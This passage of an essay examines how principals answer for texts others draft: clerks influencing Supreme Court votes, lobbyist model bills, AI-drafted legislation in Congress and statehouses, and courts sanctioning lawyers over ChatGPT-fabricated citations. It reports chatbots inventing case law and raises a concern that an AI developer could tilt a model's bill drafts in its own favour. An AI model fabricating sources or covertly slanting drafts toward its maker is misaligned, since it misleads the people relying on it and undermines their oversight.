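Peppers and Zorn asked former clerks which party they belonged to and got usable answers from 532. Justices with more Democratic clerks cast more liberal votes, even after allowing for the justices' own politics. But justices choose their clerks, and a justice who is gradually moving left may both hire more liberal clerks and cast more liberal votes, even if no clerk ever changes the justice's mind.

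Bonica and colleagues addressed this problem by using the timing of clerk hiring. Justices usually hire clerks one or two terms before the clerks start. If a justice hires in 2014 for the term that begins in 2015, her choice can reflect her views in 2014 but not a later change of mind. If the new clerks are more conservative than the last group, and her votes move to the right when they arrive, the clerks are a plausible cause.

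The researchers therefore compared changes between one term and the next:

change in conservative vote share = β × (change in clerks' ideology) + the justice's own drift + changes common to all justices

The method correctly estimates β, the effect of the clerks, if two conditions hold. Apart from a steady trend, shifts in a justice's views must not depend on her earlier views or clerks, and she must not hire clerks to suit a shift she expects later.

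The researchers scored clerks' ideology by the political candidates they had donated to. About 72 percent of the 1,599 clerks had donated at some point. The votes came from cases decided between 1960 and 2009.

When a justice's clerks were one standard deviation more conservative, the justice's share of conservative votes rose by about 1 percentage point. A standard deviation here measures the spread among all American donors. The average justice's most conservative and most liberal groups of clerks were 1.96 standard deviations apart, which gives a difference of about 2 percentage points. Since justices voted conservatively about 47 percent of the time, that is 4 percent more conservative votes. The Court averaged 92 cases a term in the 2000s, so the difference comes to roughly two votes per justice per term.

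The effect was only two votes, but it was concentrated in the cases people care about. Between the same two groups of clerks, the researchers estimated a difference of 17 percent in high-profile cases, 22 percent in legally significant ones and 12 percent where the justices were more evenly divided. The next table gives the underlying estimates, in percentage points of conservative vote share for each standard deviation of clerk ideology.

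| Type of case | Effect in these cases | Effect in all other cases |
|---|---|---|
| On the front page of the *New York Times* | 4.0 | 0.1 |
| Rated "major" by *Congressional Quarterly* | 4.6 | −0.3 |
| Justices not unanimous | 2.1 | −0.8 |
| Decided 5–4 or 6–3 | 3.2 | −0.5 |

None of the figures in the last column is clearly different from zero. Rehnquist had ruled out clerks' influence on votes, but the best evidence of it comes from some of the Court's most important votes.

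### Can the estimate be trusted?

Donations are an imperfect guide to what a clerk believed at 26. Very few clerks gave money before they worked at the Court, so the researchers mostly used gifts from later in life. Working for a justice might have changed a clerk's politics, so these later gifts could partly reflect the justice's influence. When the researchers used only gifts made within five years of the clerkship, the estimate rose slightly, to 1.2 points. They also found no sign that justices had shifted their clerks' politics, though they could check this only for the few clerks who gave both before and after the clerkship.

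Another 28 percent of clerks never donated. If their politics were much like those of the other clerks, leaving them out adds noise to the measure and makes the effect look too small. A simulation based on that assumption estimated the true effect at about 2 points. The published estimate would be too high if non-donors had stronger political views than donors, which seems unlikely.

The hiring calendar is a more serious concern, because justices do not hire as far ahead as the method ideally requires. Sixty-two former clerks reported when they got their offers, and the average was ten months before they started. Some justices were therefore hiring during the previous term. The researchers repeated the analysis using only cases argued from January to June, after nearly all of the next year's clerks had their offers. The estimate stayed at 1 point but became less certain.

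The most reassuring check compared a justice's votes with the politics of her clerks from the year before and the year after. If drift in her own views explained the result, her votes should have matched the politics of those clerks too. But only the clerks working for her at the time made a detectable difference.

In another check, the researchers replaced donations with a prediction of each clerk's ideology based on facts fixed before the job began, such as law school and previous judge. The estimate was 1.2 points, but it was so uncertain that the true figure could easily have been zero.

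The effect is probably real, and 1 point may well be too low. The researchers treated all of a justice's clerks as equally involved in every case, although one clerk often does most of the work, and this would also lower the estimate. They looked only for influence that runs along party lines, so they would miss a clerk who persuades a justice on a technical point that neither party cares about, or one who makes a ruling broader without changing who wins.

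### Delegation or persuasion

A clerk's politics could affect a justice's vote through delegation or persuasion. In delegation, the justice leaves the reading and research to the clerk and can't tell that the clerk is playing up the facts that suit one side, perhaps unintentionally. In persuasion, the clerk argues for a result and convinces the justice.

Bonica and colleagues reasoned that delegation and persuasion should produce different patterns of influence. Justices delegate most when they are least interested, so influence through delegation should be greatest in minor cases and among justices who rely most on their clerks. Persuasion should work best when the justice is unsure and the clerk cares about the result, which is more likely in close and important cases. They found the influence in close and important cases and concluded that it came mostly from persuasion.

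Clerks still had more influence in high-profile and legally significant cases when the researchers excluded unanimous decisions. They did this to check whether clerks had less influence in minor cases because those cases are often easy and leave a clerk nothing to change by either route.

But a slanted memo could produce the same pattern. A clerk who feels strongly about abortion has more reason to slant a memo on abortion than one on tax. A justice who is nearly undecided is also easier to sway, so omitting one precedent may change the justice's vote in a close case and make no difference in a lopsided one. The results are evidence against careless delegation, in which a bored justice lets the clerk decide, but they are much weaker evidence against a clerk influencing a justice who cares a great deal, by selecting the material the justice works from.

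A more direct test is whether clerks have more influence over justices who delegate more. Bonica and colleagues tested this with two measures of delegation: Rosenthal and Yoon's scores, and records of which justices had clerks write first drafts. Both estimates suggested that clerks have more influence over justices who delegate more, but both were too imprecise to settle the question. Sorting cases by how the justices voted is also somewhat circular, because a clerk who talks one justice out of joining a unanimous decision causes the case to be counted as divided.

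Some cases fit neither route neatly. Bonica and colleagues retell a story from Posner's clerkship with Brennan. Posner apparently misunderstood Brennan's instructions for drafting the opinion in *Sanders v. United States* (1963) and wrote it for the side that had lost the vote. Brennan and his colleagues found the draft so convincing that they changed their votes to match it.

### Attention in important cases

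On the Supreme Court, clerks' politics mattered most in cases that split the justices 5–4 or were heading for the front page. The justices can hardly have overlooked those cases, so the clerks' influence evidently didn't come from inattention. Concentrating on the hardest and most important cases, as Judge Beverly Martin did, is therefore a sensible way to catch a clerk's mistakes, but it may not remove most of a clerk's political influence.

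A justice who takes more interest in a case may even be influenced more by her clerk, because the two will probably discuss it more. To find what a memo leaves out, she has to read the briefs or the record, preferably before hearing the clerk's view.

Bonica and colleagues find persuasion less troubling than delegation because the justice still makes the decision. That is a fair point about responsibility. Some persuasion is clearly good, as when a clerk finds a decisive fact in the record and the justice changes her vote. But liberal and conservative clerks work from the same record, so if the vote depends on which one the justice hired, the facts alone can't explain it. Justice Antonin Scalia often deliberately hired a liberal clerk, perhaps for this reason.

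Supreme Court justices are also unusually hard to mislead. They have far more legal experience than their clerks, they receive written arguments from both sides, and eight colleagues are deciding the same case. Yet their votes still reflected their clerks' politics. A principal who hears about an important matter only from the drafter has none of these protections, and reading the draft closely will not provide them.

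## Who writes the bills that legislators introduce?

Legislators, unlike Supreme Court justices, do not always know who wrote their drafts. Kay Khan, a Massachusetts state representative, told a reporter that she and a colleague had written her bill for a tiered tax on sugary drinks. When the reporter pressed her, she spoke to an aide and then said the American Heart Association had "apparently" been helping in the background. The exchange comes from a two-year investigation that *USA Today*, the *Arizona Republic* and the Center for Public Integrity, a nonprofit newsroom, published in 2019.

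Many state legislators have little or no staff to help them with bills. Members of the US Congress have more help, including an office of professional drafters, so more people usually work on their bills.

### From an idea to a bill

Suppose a member of the House of Representatives wants the government to help homeowners pay for flood defences. She gives the idea to a legislative assistant in her office. The assistant may talk to the staff of the committee that handles the subject, since it will decide whether the bill goes any further. Lobbyists and advocacy groups can offer wording at any point. The assistant then takes the idea, or a rough text, to the House Office of the Legislative Counsel, whose nonpartisan lawyers draft for any member who asks.

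The lawyers first have to find out what "help" means, which could be a tax deduction, a tax credit, a tax exclusion or a grant. Wade Ballou, who ran the office from 2016 to 2024, offered this set of choices as an example of what AI gets wrong, according to The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws*. The choice changes who benefits. If a homeowner who pays tax at 12 percent spends $10,000 on a flood wall, a deduction for the full cost saves her $1,200. A credit for the full cost saves her up to $10,000, depending on how much tax she owes. A neighbour too poor to owe any tax gets nothing from the deduction or from an ordinary credit. A grant would reach him, but Congress would have to fund it and an agency would have to distribute it.

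Next, the lawyers fit the member's choice into existing law, where small mistakes matter. If the bill defines "State" as the 50 states, it could exclude Washington, DC, and tribal nations. If it cites the wrong section of a statute, it may amend a provision the member didn't mean to change.

Warren Burke, who now runs the office, told a House subcommittee in April 2025 that it helps members achieve "clear, faithful, and coherent expressions of legislative policies" (*Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel*). Members choose the policies. A lawyer can tell a member that a deduction would do little for poor homeowners, but the member decides whether that matters. The office would draft the bill just as carefully if the idea had come from a company that makes flood walls.

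The office does give her a good chance to find out what her bill would do. Burke said its lawyers teach congressional staff to understand and explain legislation, mainly by drafting alongside them, so that the staff can advise members on whether a text achieves its purpose. He also said the lawyers have too much other work to do this as often as the House needs.

### Three drafts for every bill

In the 118th Congress (2023–2024), the office prepared 30,494 bills and 21,484 amendments. Members introduced 10,564 bills, so at least 65 percent of the bills the office prepared were never introduced. The office had 61 attorneys in the first year and 68 in the second, so each prepared an average of roughly 400 bills and amendments per year. These ranged from very short texts to bills of a thousand pages or more.

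The House has paid for more attorneys, but the new ones are less experienced. The table's figures up to 2023 come from Ballou (2024), who was still in charge at the time, and the last row comes from Burke.

| Year | Attorneys | Average years of experience |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 49 | 16.4 |
| 2019 | 49 | 14.4 |
| 2021 | 57 | 11.8 |
| 2023 | 61 | 12.7 |
| April 2025 | 73 | 12.1 |

When Burke testified again in March 2026, the office had 78 attorneys, and 58 percent had served less than ten years. The Next Web reports that average experience had fallen by 22 percent since the 116th Congress. That would put the average at about 11 years.

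The falling average overstates the problem, because hiring beginners lowers an office's average even if nobody leaves. Multiplying the two columns gives about 800 years of combined experience in 2017 and about 880 in April 2025, so the office as a whole gained experience. But members need someone who knows their particular area of law, and the most experienced attorneys have become scarcer. The share who had served for 30 years or more fell from 19 percent in 2018 to 9 percent in April 2025. The attorneys who know an area best also have to train newcomers in it, which leaves them less time to draft.

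To save time, the office has created what Burke called a "formatting only" track. A client who already has a text can ask the office to format it as a bill without legal review. Burke explained that legislative proposals serve "a variety of legitimate goals" and that not every client wants a full review. Skipping review is sensible for a bill that a member introduces only to make a point. But a client who cannot tell a good draft from a bad one will also struggle to judge whether the draft needs a lawyer, and an unreviewed bill looks much like any other.

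Members have also lost some of the people who might have caught a mistake earlier. Noveck (2025) told a House panel that committee staffs are about 40 percent smaller than in 1980. In-house expertise at the agencies that do research, audits and budget estimates for Congress has shrunk by 45 percent since the mid-1970s. In its 2024 *Loper Bright* ruling, the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to federal agencies' readings of unclear statutes, so Congress can rely less on an agency to sort out vague wording later.

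### Deciding before drafting

Congress used to decide what a tax law should do before anyone wrote it. TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* describes this practice, drawing on interviews with government tax lawyers that Shu-Yi Oei and Leigh Osofsky published in 2019. Members and specialist staff first settled the policy in a meeting called a "conceptual markup". Ward Hussey, the House's chief tax drafter for much of the period after the Second World War, then grilled the staff about their choices, the consequences and the alternatives. He and his colleague John Buckley wrote the text only after that.

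The House tax committee stopped holding purely conceptual markups in the mid-1990s, when its chairman, Bill Archer, began to require legislative text beforehand. More proposals arrived from outside groups, and more people took part in the drafting.

Under the old practice, members decided on the policy before they read the text, so they could check one against the other, as a justice can after working out the reasons for a ruling before reading the clerk's draft. If the text comes first, members have to infer the policy from the wording and may never notice a choice that the drafter made for them. Hussey's questions would have revealed many of those choices. But the old practice also gave a lot of power to one or two drafters, and people who worked in a system can easily remember it as better than it was.

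### Ten thousand near-copies

A model bill is a text that an outside group writes for legislators to introduce as their own. These groups include companies, trade associations, charities and ideological organisations, and legislators in dozens of states may introduce the same text.

To find out how common this is, the three newsrooms collected nearly a million bills that US legislators introduced between 2010 and October 2018. They built two tools to look for shared language, according to the Online Journalism Awards' *Copy, Paste, Legislate*. *USA Today* and the *Arizona Republic* found at least 10,000 bills that were almost entirely copies of model legislation. More than 2,100 of them became law, according to the National Press Foundation's *Tracking Copycat Bills*.

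Their tool reduced each word to its root, so that "walks" and "walked" both became "walk". It then looked for bills that shared at least one keyword and one string of six words with a model bill. It scored each matching pair out of 100, based on the length of the longest shared string and the number of shared strings of at least five words and of at least ten. The reporters counted only bills that scored at least 80. The Center for Public Integrity estimates that another 10,000 scored below 80.

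Suppose a model bill contains the words "an employer who requires disclosure of a password". If a legislator changes "requires" to "required", such a tool still finds the match, because both words have the same root. But if the legislator writes "a business that makes its staff reveal their login details", the tool finds no match, even though the rule is almost the same, because the two phrases don't share even two words in a row.

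Comparing bills with known models also misses any bill that a lobbyist wrote for one legislator and never reused. For both reasons, 10,000 is probably a low estimate of how many bills outsiders drafted. The figure is less useful for showing how legislators got the text, since a legislator may have copied a neighbouring state's law without knowing that a trade group was behind it. When the Associated Press later did its own matching, its reporters also read the bills, and they warned in The Independent that some model bills share language with one another, so a match with one does not prove it was the source.

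Journalists can trace a single bill to its author through ordinary reporting. One on the Center for Public Integrity's team found that the Automotive Trade Association Executives, an industry group, had written a bill for car dealers. By the time he published the story, legislators in 11 states had introduced versions of the bill. Two states had adopted it and four others were considering it.

### Why legislators copy

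Reporters interviewed 44 legislators who had sponsored model bills. Most knew which organisation had written the text and saw nothing wrong with using it. "We should not spend all of our time creating the wheel," said James Sanders, a Democratic state senator in New York. Some said they had tailored the bill to their state, but in most cases the differences in wording were minor.

The legislators' main defence was that they lack the time that companies and interest groups have to study what a bill would do. That is often true. Vermont's legislators have no offices and no paid staff, and South Dakota's senators have no full-time staff. A legislator in either state who refuses all outside drafts may get a worse bill or no bill at all.

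Some laws also work only if several states pass much the same text. Bo Watson, a Republican state senator in Tennessee, defended one such model bill, which made it easier for doctors to work in more than one state. The need for uniformity was less clear for other bills, but legislators argued for it anyway, including some who usually insist on states' rights.

Copying a model bill can be a deliberate choice. Melissa Melendez, a Republican in the California Assembly, started with a goal and then searched online or asked think tanks for a model that would achieve it, so she could judge the text against that goal. Shelby Maldonado, a Democrat in Rhode Island, started with a model that the American Heart Association brought to her.

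Sponsoring a bill without knowing its source is much harder to defend. A quarter of the 44 interviewed said they could not recall where the idea had come from, and several more had signed on without realising that an interest group had written the bill. The sample is small and limited to people who agreed to be interviewed, so it is weak evidence about legislators in general. Some sponsors may also have said they had forgotten to avoid naming the source.

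### A drafter with another principal

A law clerk may have strong political views but works for the judge, whereas a lobbyist who drafts a bill is paid to get a client's wording into law. A legislator should therefore expect the text to favour the client, even if the lobbyist is honest about what it says.

This makes the lobbyist's expertise hard to use. Suppose the makers of flood walls offer our member of Congress a text that limits the credit to "permanent engineered barriers". They know far more than she does about flood defences, and they may have a good reason to exclude sandbags. But the phrase may also exclude a competitor's cheaper product. She cannot tell from the text why they chose the phrase, and if she asks them, they will cite the good reason and leave out the competitor.

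The lawyers in the Office of the Legislative Counsel might not help. They could tell her that "engineered" needs a definition, and write one. But their job is to express her policy faithfully, and as far as they know, excluding other products is her policy. They may even make the clause more effective by closing off readings that would have let the competitor in.

Some lobbyists do have reason to be careful, because a group that embarrasses a legislator may not get another bill introduced. The legislators in the 2019 investigation said that the value of a model bill depended on the quality of the group behind it, but which groups they trusted depended largely on their party. Relying on party may help a legislator judge whether a group shares her general aims, but it won't help her much in judging a particular definition in a bill.

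The nearest equivalent in court to a legislator introducing a lobbyist's bill is a judge signing findings that the winning side's lawyers wrote. In *Anderson v. Bessemer City*, the losing side saw the draft and objected to it in detail before the judge adopted it. A bill may get similar scrutiny, because opponents can testify at a hearing and offer amendments. But nobody has to tell them who wrote the bill, and people who would be harmed by one of its definitions may not have a lobbyist.

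Critics of model bills therefore want legislators to disclose who wrote them. Dawn Penich-Thacker of Save Our Schools Arizona, which has fought a school voucher programme, told the Center for Public Integrity that the public should know when legislators advance bills written by outsiders. Disclosure would take little effort and would at least give the member's staff a reason to ask a competitor what "permanent engineered barriers" excludes, though it wouldn't explain the phrase itself. Sponsors who didn't know an interest group had written their bills would have had to find out.

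### AI drafts reach the House

In 2023 Ted Lieu, a California congressman, introduced a ChatGPT-generated resolution supporting Congress's focus on AI. He called it the first piece of federal legislation written by AI. When *Politico* examined AI drafting in the House in August 2026, four staff members who work on bills said it was becoming routine. According to The Next Web's account of that report, the Office of the Legislative Counsel spends "more time trying to fix AI-drafted legislation" than it would spend writing the bill itself.

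That claim comes from one unnamed person who has advised the office on technology, and nobody appears to have timed the work. Burke made a more careful claim in his March testimony, writing that text from outside the office, whether written by a human or a computer, often takes significantly longer to review and revise. He also wrote that the office was "bracing for AI to expand our workload", which suggests he expected most of the increase to come later.

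The office received 23,239 requests in the first 13 months of the current Congress, only 5.7 percent more than the 21,979 it received in the same part of the previous Congress. The 72 percent rise cited by *Politico* covered only the first 60 days, in early 2025. The office had 61 attorneys in 2023 and 78 in 2025, so requests per attorney fell by about a sixth. If AI is straining the office, it is probably because each request takes longer.

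When a staff member brings an idea to a drafting attorney, the attorney asks questions and writes down the answers in legal language. If the staff member brings 20 pages from a chatbot instead, the attorney has to work out which parts reflect a decision. Suppose the draft defines "State" as the 50 states, which leaves out Washington, DC. If a lobbyist had written it, somebody would know whether the omission was deliberate, although the lobbyist might not want to say. With a chatbot's draft, nobody may have considered the question. The attorney has to raise it with the staff member, along with every other choice in the text, and then check all the citations.

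Software can do some of that checking. The House's Comparative Print Suite shows exactly how a bill would change the US Code, the official collection of federal statutes, and returns an error if it can't place a change with confidence. This should catch many references to the wrong place in a statute, which Ari Hershowitz, a lawyer and technologist who has worked with the office, called "a guaranteed way of introducing thousands of bugs into our legal system". The tool cannot determine whether the member meant to leave out Washington.

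Charlotte Lee, who helped design the Comparative Print Suite, said that the members and interest groups who send drafts to the office could write with AI, while the office's attorneys could not use commercially available AI systems. A group in the office is now evaluating Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, for work such as legal research.

Nobody knows how much AI-written text has become law. *Politico* knew of no bill written entirely by AI that had come to a vote in the House or the Senate. But the bills that did come to a vote could still contain many AI-written clauses, and one staff member said that people who use AI tend not to talk about it.

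### A summary with the chatbot's name on it

In the summer of 2026 the office of Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida congresswoman, accidentally revealed that it had used a chatbot to summarise an amendment to the annual defence bill. The first line of the summary filed with the amendment contained a time stamp and the words "Claude responded:", because a member of her staff had pasted in the chatbot's answer without cleaning it up. When people noticed, Luna wrote, "Most staff use it," according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight*. She said that her office had not used AI to write the amendment itself, and that she had told her staff to double-check.

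The stray words did no harm, but they are good evidence that nobody in her office read even the first line of the summary before filing it. If the staff member had deleted that line, nobody outside the office would have known that Claude wrote the rest. Few members can have read every amendment to the 2025 defence bill, so a wrong summary could lead members to vote for something they did not intend. Members filed more than 1,387 amendments at the House Rules Committee, by Burke's count, and 338 went into the bill.

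Luna's office broke no House rule. Both chambers have approved chatbots for official work. Roll Call's *Congress has been slow on AI. This staffer tried his own thing* (2026) reports that the House list includes Copilot, Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude, and that the Senate's security staff were assessing about 40 more tools in April 2026. Under House guidance, staff may not give a chatbot sensitive information such as constituents' details, make deepfakes, use AI for personnel decisions or let AI finalise legislation. They may therefore use a chatbot to draft a bill, as long as a person finalises it.

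A person can make the last edit to a text without checking its substance. A staffer who corrects a comma in a chatbot's bill and sends it on for "formatting only" has arguably obeyed the rule, although nobody has checked whether the bill does what the legislator wants. A rule that required a named person to explain each definition and citation would be harder to satisfy without checking the bill.

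Enforcement is weak. Staff who break the rules can lose their AI access or their jobs, and can even face fines or prison, but *Washington Post* reporters writing in the *Inquirer* could not find anyone who knew of a penalty being imposed. Detection depends largely on staff reporting their colleagues or themselves, and most of those interviewed did not know the rules. One former senior aide described his office's approach as "a free-for-all".

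Individual offices can set stricter rules, and a few check whether staff follow them. Senator Elissa Slotkin's office does unannounced spot checks. In other offices, staff break the rules, as Judge Julien Neals's intern did. A Republican press secretary whose office tightly limits AI use found her own assistant violating those limits.

AI is also used in the process that is supposed to test a bill. A Republican aide told the reporters that he used Copilot to write amendments to spending bills, and that his subcommittee had used AI to suggest witnesses for a hearing and help write the questions. If the same system helps draft a bill and plan its hearing, problems missed in the draft may also be missed at the hearing.

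### Statehouses without staff

State legislators have more to gain from AI drafters, because many have nobody else to ask for help drafting. Many state legislatures also have no rules on AI. Amber Hulse, a Republican state senator in South Dakota, uses AI for almost everything, including writing legislation. Alexander Kolodin, a Republican in the Arizona House, used ChatGPT to draft part of a 2024 bill on political deepfakes, according to NPR's *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used to write* (2026).

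Monique Priestley, a Democrat in the Vermont House, uses AI more cautiously. McQue's *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* describes how Priestley used it to compare how states protect the personal data they hold. The search found a law called the State Information Practices Act. She then asked the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, whether it had been involved with the law, and introduced a bill based on California's version. She also uploads draft bills to a chatbot for suggestions, but has another person review the results.

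Priestley's bill still drew on another state's text and an advocacy group's advice, as many bills did before AI, and the chatbot helped her find both. A legislator who asks a chatbot for a finished bill may get borrowed text without knowing it, because chatbots learn from existing laws and presumably from thousands of model bills. An interest group's definition could then appear in the bill with no sign of its source. Because a chatbot can reword a model bill in seconds, the kind of text matching the newsrooms used in 2019 would find fewer of the copies.

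Staff in Vermont have raised a related worry with Priestley. A lobbyist could use AI to write an amendment and hand it to a committee chair, bypassing the legislature's lawyers, and the amendment might become law without any lawyer having read it. Priestley knew of no case where this had happened.

California Assembly member Maggy Krell planned to introduce a state constitutional amendment on 7 December 2026 that would bar AI from replacing human decision-making in lawmaking but still allow its use for research and analysis. A law would be invalid if AI had replaced human judgement in making it. The amendment needs the approval of two-thirds of both houses and then of the voters.

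Krell did not explain how anyone would show that AI had made the decision. Courts face the same difficulty when judges copy a party's text, and they have mostly dealt with it by presuming that the judge decided. More would be at stake under her amendment, because a successful challenge could invalidate an entire statute. Legislators might respond by keeping better records of who decided what, or by keeping no record of AI use, which would be the easier way to protect a law.

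Like a lobbyist, an AI drafter may in effect serve someone besides the legislator. The companies that build these systems have a strong interest in how legislators regulate AI, and Priestley worries that one of them could tilt its model's drafts in its own favour. McQue's account contains no evidence that any company has done so. When Priestley asked chatbots about the harms of AI, she was surprised that they gave her data showing it was risky. This is mildly reassuring, but a company that wanted to influence a bill would have little reason to make its chatbot deny that AI is dangerous. It would benefit far more from a narrow definition of "developer", which a legislator with no staff would be unlikely to notice.

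## How do senior lawyers and executives answer for texts they did not write?

A lawyer who signs a brief without checking it can lose her fee, her place in the case and eventually her licence, even if a colleague wrote it, whereas a legislator faces no penalty for introducing a bill she has not read. Ministers, chief executives and presidents also put their names to other people's work, and the law holds them responsible for it in quite different ways.

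### From associate to partner to court

In a large law firm, an associate typically researches the law and writes the first draft of a brief. A partner revises it and sends it back. The associate makes the changes, someone gives final approval, and one lawyer signs and files the brief, often with several colleagues' names in the signature block.

American lawyers owe two kinds of duty along this chain. The first comes from each state's rules of professional conduct, which mostly follow models written by the American Bar Association (ABA). Model Rule 5.1 covers the supervision of other lawyers, and the Nebraska Judicial Branch's *§ 3-505.1. Responsibilities of a partner or supervisory lawyer* is that state's version. Partners must make reasonable efforts to ensure that the firm has measures to keep its lawyers within the rules, and direct supervisors must do the same to ensure that the lawyers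 they supervise follow the rules. A few experienced lawyers in a small firm can usually supervise one another informally, while a large firm may need formal procedures.

A supervisor is responsible for a subordinate's misconduct if she ordered it, knowingly approved it, or learned of it in time to limit the damage and did nothing. If she knew nothing, she may still have broken her own duty to supervise. If an associate cites an invented case, for example, a partner who never asked how he did his research has probably broken that duty, while a partner who had trained him and arranged for someone to check his citations probably has not.

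Model Rule 5.3 applies the same scheme to paralegals and other nonlawyers. In Formal Opinion 512 (2024), the ABA's ethics committee applied both rules to generative AI. Managers should set clear policies on its use, and supervisors should make reasonable efforts to see that staff use it properly. How much checking a lawyer must do depends on the tool and the task.

The second kind of duty comes with the signature. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who files a paper certifies, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that its legal arguments have a proper basis. She does not guarantee that every line is correct, but the Supreme Court confirmed in 1991 that the standard is objective. A lawyer who sincerely believed a fake case was real still breaches the rule if a reasonable lawyer would have looked it up.

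The Supreme Court has called the signer's responsibility "personal, nondelegable". On that basis, it ruled in 1989 that courts could sanction only the lawyer who signed, not the firm. Rule 11 now makes the firm jointly responsible, barring exceptional circumstances.

### A partner's citations in Alabama

Supervision is mostly designed to catch junior lawyers' mistakes. But in *Johnson v. Dunn*, a 2025 case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama, a partner made the mistake and a more junior lawyer failed to catch it.

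The law firm Butler Snow was defending a former head of Alabama's prison system against a lawsuit by a prisoner, Frankie Johnson. In May 2025 William Cranford, a lawyer below the rank of partner, drafted two routine motions and sent them to his supervisors. One supervisor, Matthew Reeves, got cases from ChatGPT to support two of the arguments and added them without looking them up.

Cranford checked the additions for grammar and typing errors, then signed and filed the motions. He did not usually check citations that his supervisors had added. William Lunsford, who led the practice group, had not seen the first motion. He skimmed the second on a Sunday night and replied within about 15 minutes that he had no changes. He had looked mainly at the facts and bold headings because Reeves had already reviewed the draft.

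Johnson's lawyers found five false citations. According to Lunsford, his group expected whoever added a citation to have checked it, and he would not have expected Cranford to check citations added by a senior colleague. This practice avoids a lot of duplicate work, but it means each citation is checked only by the person who added it, who is also the most likely to believe it is correct.

Lunsford also said that in more than ten years he had never known Reeves to add a citation without validating it. Judge Anna Manasco was unimpressed, because Lunsford had described nothing he did that would have shown him whether Reeves was checking them. He may well have been right about Reeves. Butler Snow paid another firm to check more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings by the lawyers involved, and it found no other fabrications. That record would have made almost anyone trust Reeves, so it was a poor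 substitute for opening the cases.

Manasco reprimanded Reeves, Cranford and Lunsford, removed them from the case and referred them to their licensing authorities. She also ordered them to send her ruling to their clients, their opponents and the judge in each of their pending cases. Other courts had mostly imposed fines of $500 to $5,000, and she thought the number of new cases showed that such fines did not work. Butler Snow pointed out that real precedents supported the same arguments. Manasco called that "pure luck" and gave no credit for it.

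The court did not sanction two other lawyers whose names appeared in the signature blocks. One was an associate who had received the drafts by email but had not worked on them, and Cranford had listed the other by mistake. Lunsford had done little more work on the motions than they had, but he had allowed the use of his name and was in charge of the team.

Manasco also released the firm, because it had taken reasonable precautions. In June 2023 it had warned all its lawyers about AI, and it required written permission from a practice group leader before anyone used ChatGPT for research. But this rule depended on people asking, and Lunsford had never received a request and did not know that anyone in his group was using AI for court filings. The firm now requires someone to confirm that every citation in a filing exists, is accurate and is relevant. This is a better control because it works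 even if nobody admits to using AI.

The firm may also have benefited because Rule 11 does not cover motions about discovery, the stage at which the parties obtain evidence from each other. Both motions were about discovery, so Manasco had to use the court's inherent power to discipline lawyers, which requires bad faith or something close to it. She found that in the three lawyers' conduct but not in the firm's. Under Rule 11, the firm would have had to show exceptional circumstances to avoid sharing the blame.

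### Changing "me" to "we"

In England, a solicitor usually deals with the client and hires a barrister to write the main court documents and argue the case. The solicitor therefore oversees someone who is supposed to be the greater expert. The High Court of Justice's *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025) is about a solicitor who relied on a barrister still in training.

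Frederick Ayinde was challenging his local council's failure to give him temporary housing. Haringey Law Centre, a charity, represented him and hired Sarah Forey, a pupil barrister. She wrote and signed a document that cited five cases that do not exist. She also wrote that the council had to house him while it reviewed his case, but the statute only permits this.

Forey's chambers, the group of barristers training her, should have made the first check. She said nobody checked any of her written work in the second half of her training, though her chambers denied that her supervision was inadequate. The law centre should have made the second check, but its practice was to trust barristers' citations.

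A third chance came on 4 February 2025, when the council's solicitor wrote that he could not find the cases. Two weeks later he wrote that they did not exist. Sunnelah Hussain, a paralegal at the law centre, repeatedly asked Forey for copies. In March Forey instead sent a draft reply that dismissed the fake cases as "cosmetic errors", and asked whether Hussain or her supervisor could review it. The supervisor, solicitor Victor Amadigwe, answered, "You can send it, but change 'me' to 'we' and 'I' to 'we'".

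Amadigwe's approval of the draft is a clear example of rubber-stamping. An opponent had given him a specific warning, and the draft did not answer it. Amadigwe's only edit made the whole team responsible for Forey's excuse.

A judge ordered Forey and the law centre to pay the council £2,000 each. Legal Futures' *Judge condemns lawyers who produced “fake citations” to court* reports that he also cut Forey's fee by £2,000 and disallowed £5,000 of the law centre's. Two more senior judges then referred Forey and Amadigwe to their regulators.

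They cleared Hussain, a paralegal, completely. At the earlier hearing she had appeared to be the author of the "cosmetic errors" email because she had sent it. The team later gave up its right to keep its internal messages confidential, and those messages saved her reputation by showing that Forey had written the email and Amadigwe had approved it.

Forey denied using AI, though she later said she might have relied on AI summaries in search results without realising. The court thought she had either invented the cases deliberately or used AI and lied about it, and that either would be contempt of court. It decided not to prosecute her, partly because she was so junior and the people who trained her might share the blame. It asked the regulator to examine her supervision too.

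The same judgment deals with an £89.4 million claim against Qatar National Bank. The client, Hamad Al-Haroun, did the legal research himself, partly with AI tools, and his solicitor, Abid Hussain, relied on it in his own witness statement without checking it. Of the 45 citations given to the court, 18 were to cases that do not exist. One of these was attributed to the judge who was reading it. The court found it extraordinary that a lawyer had relied on his client for legal research, and referred Hussain to his regulator.

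A barrister who had also seen Al-Haroun's papers advised against making the application but, according to the solicitor's side, did not mention that the citations were fake. The court did not refer him, because he had not put the material before a judge. He was still probably the person best placed to notice the fake citations, and a rule that covers only the person who files the text gives such a reader little reason to speak up.

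According to the High Court of Justice, a lawyer who uses someone else's AI research has the same duty to check it as one who relies on a trainee's work. The court also concluded that publishing guidance had not been enough. At future hearings of this kind, lawyers can expect judges to ask whether managing partners and heads of chambers took practical steps to prevent misuse of AI.

### Late signers and second checks

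American courts disagree about how to treat a lawyer who signs at the last minute. A firm from another state often needs local counsel, a lawyer admitted to the local court who files what the firm has written. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case in which three lawyers broke conduct rules over AI-generated citations. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The third, the local counsel, said he had received the brief at the last minute, but took responsibility for its errors.

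Other judges have been stricter. *Johnson v. Dunn* cites a federal court in Florida that sanctioned local counsel who had no part in drafting, and one in Wyoming that sanctioned lawyers who had not received the motions before a colleague filed them. The Delaware outcome seems fairer to the individual lawyer. But if courts regularly spare late signers, firms will have less reason to send a brief early enough for the signers to read it.

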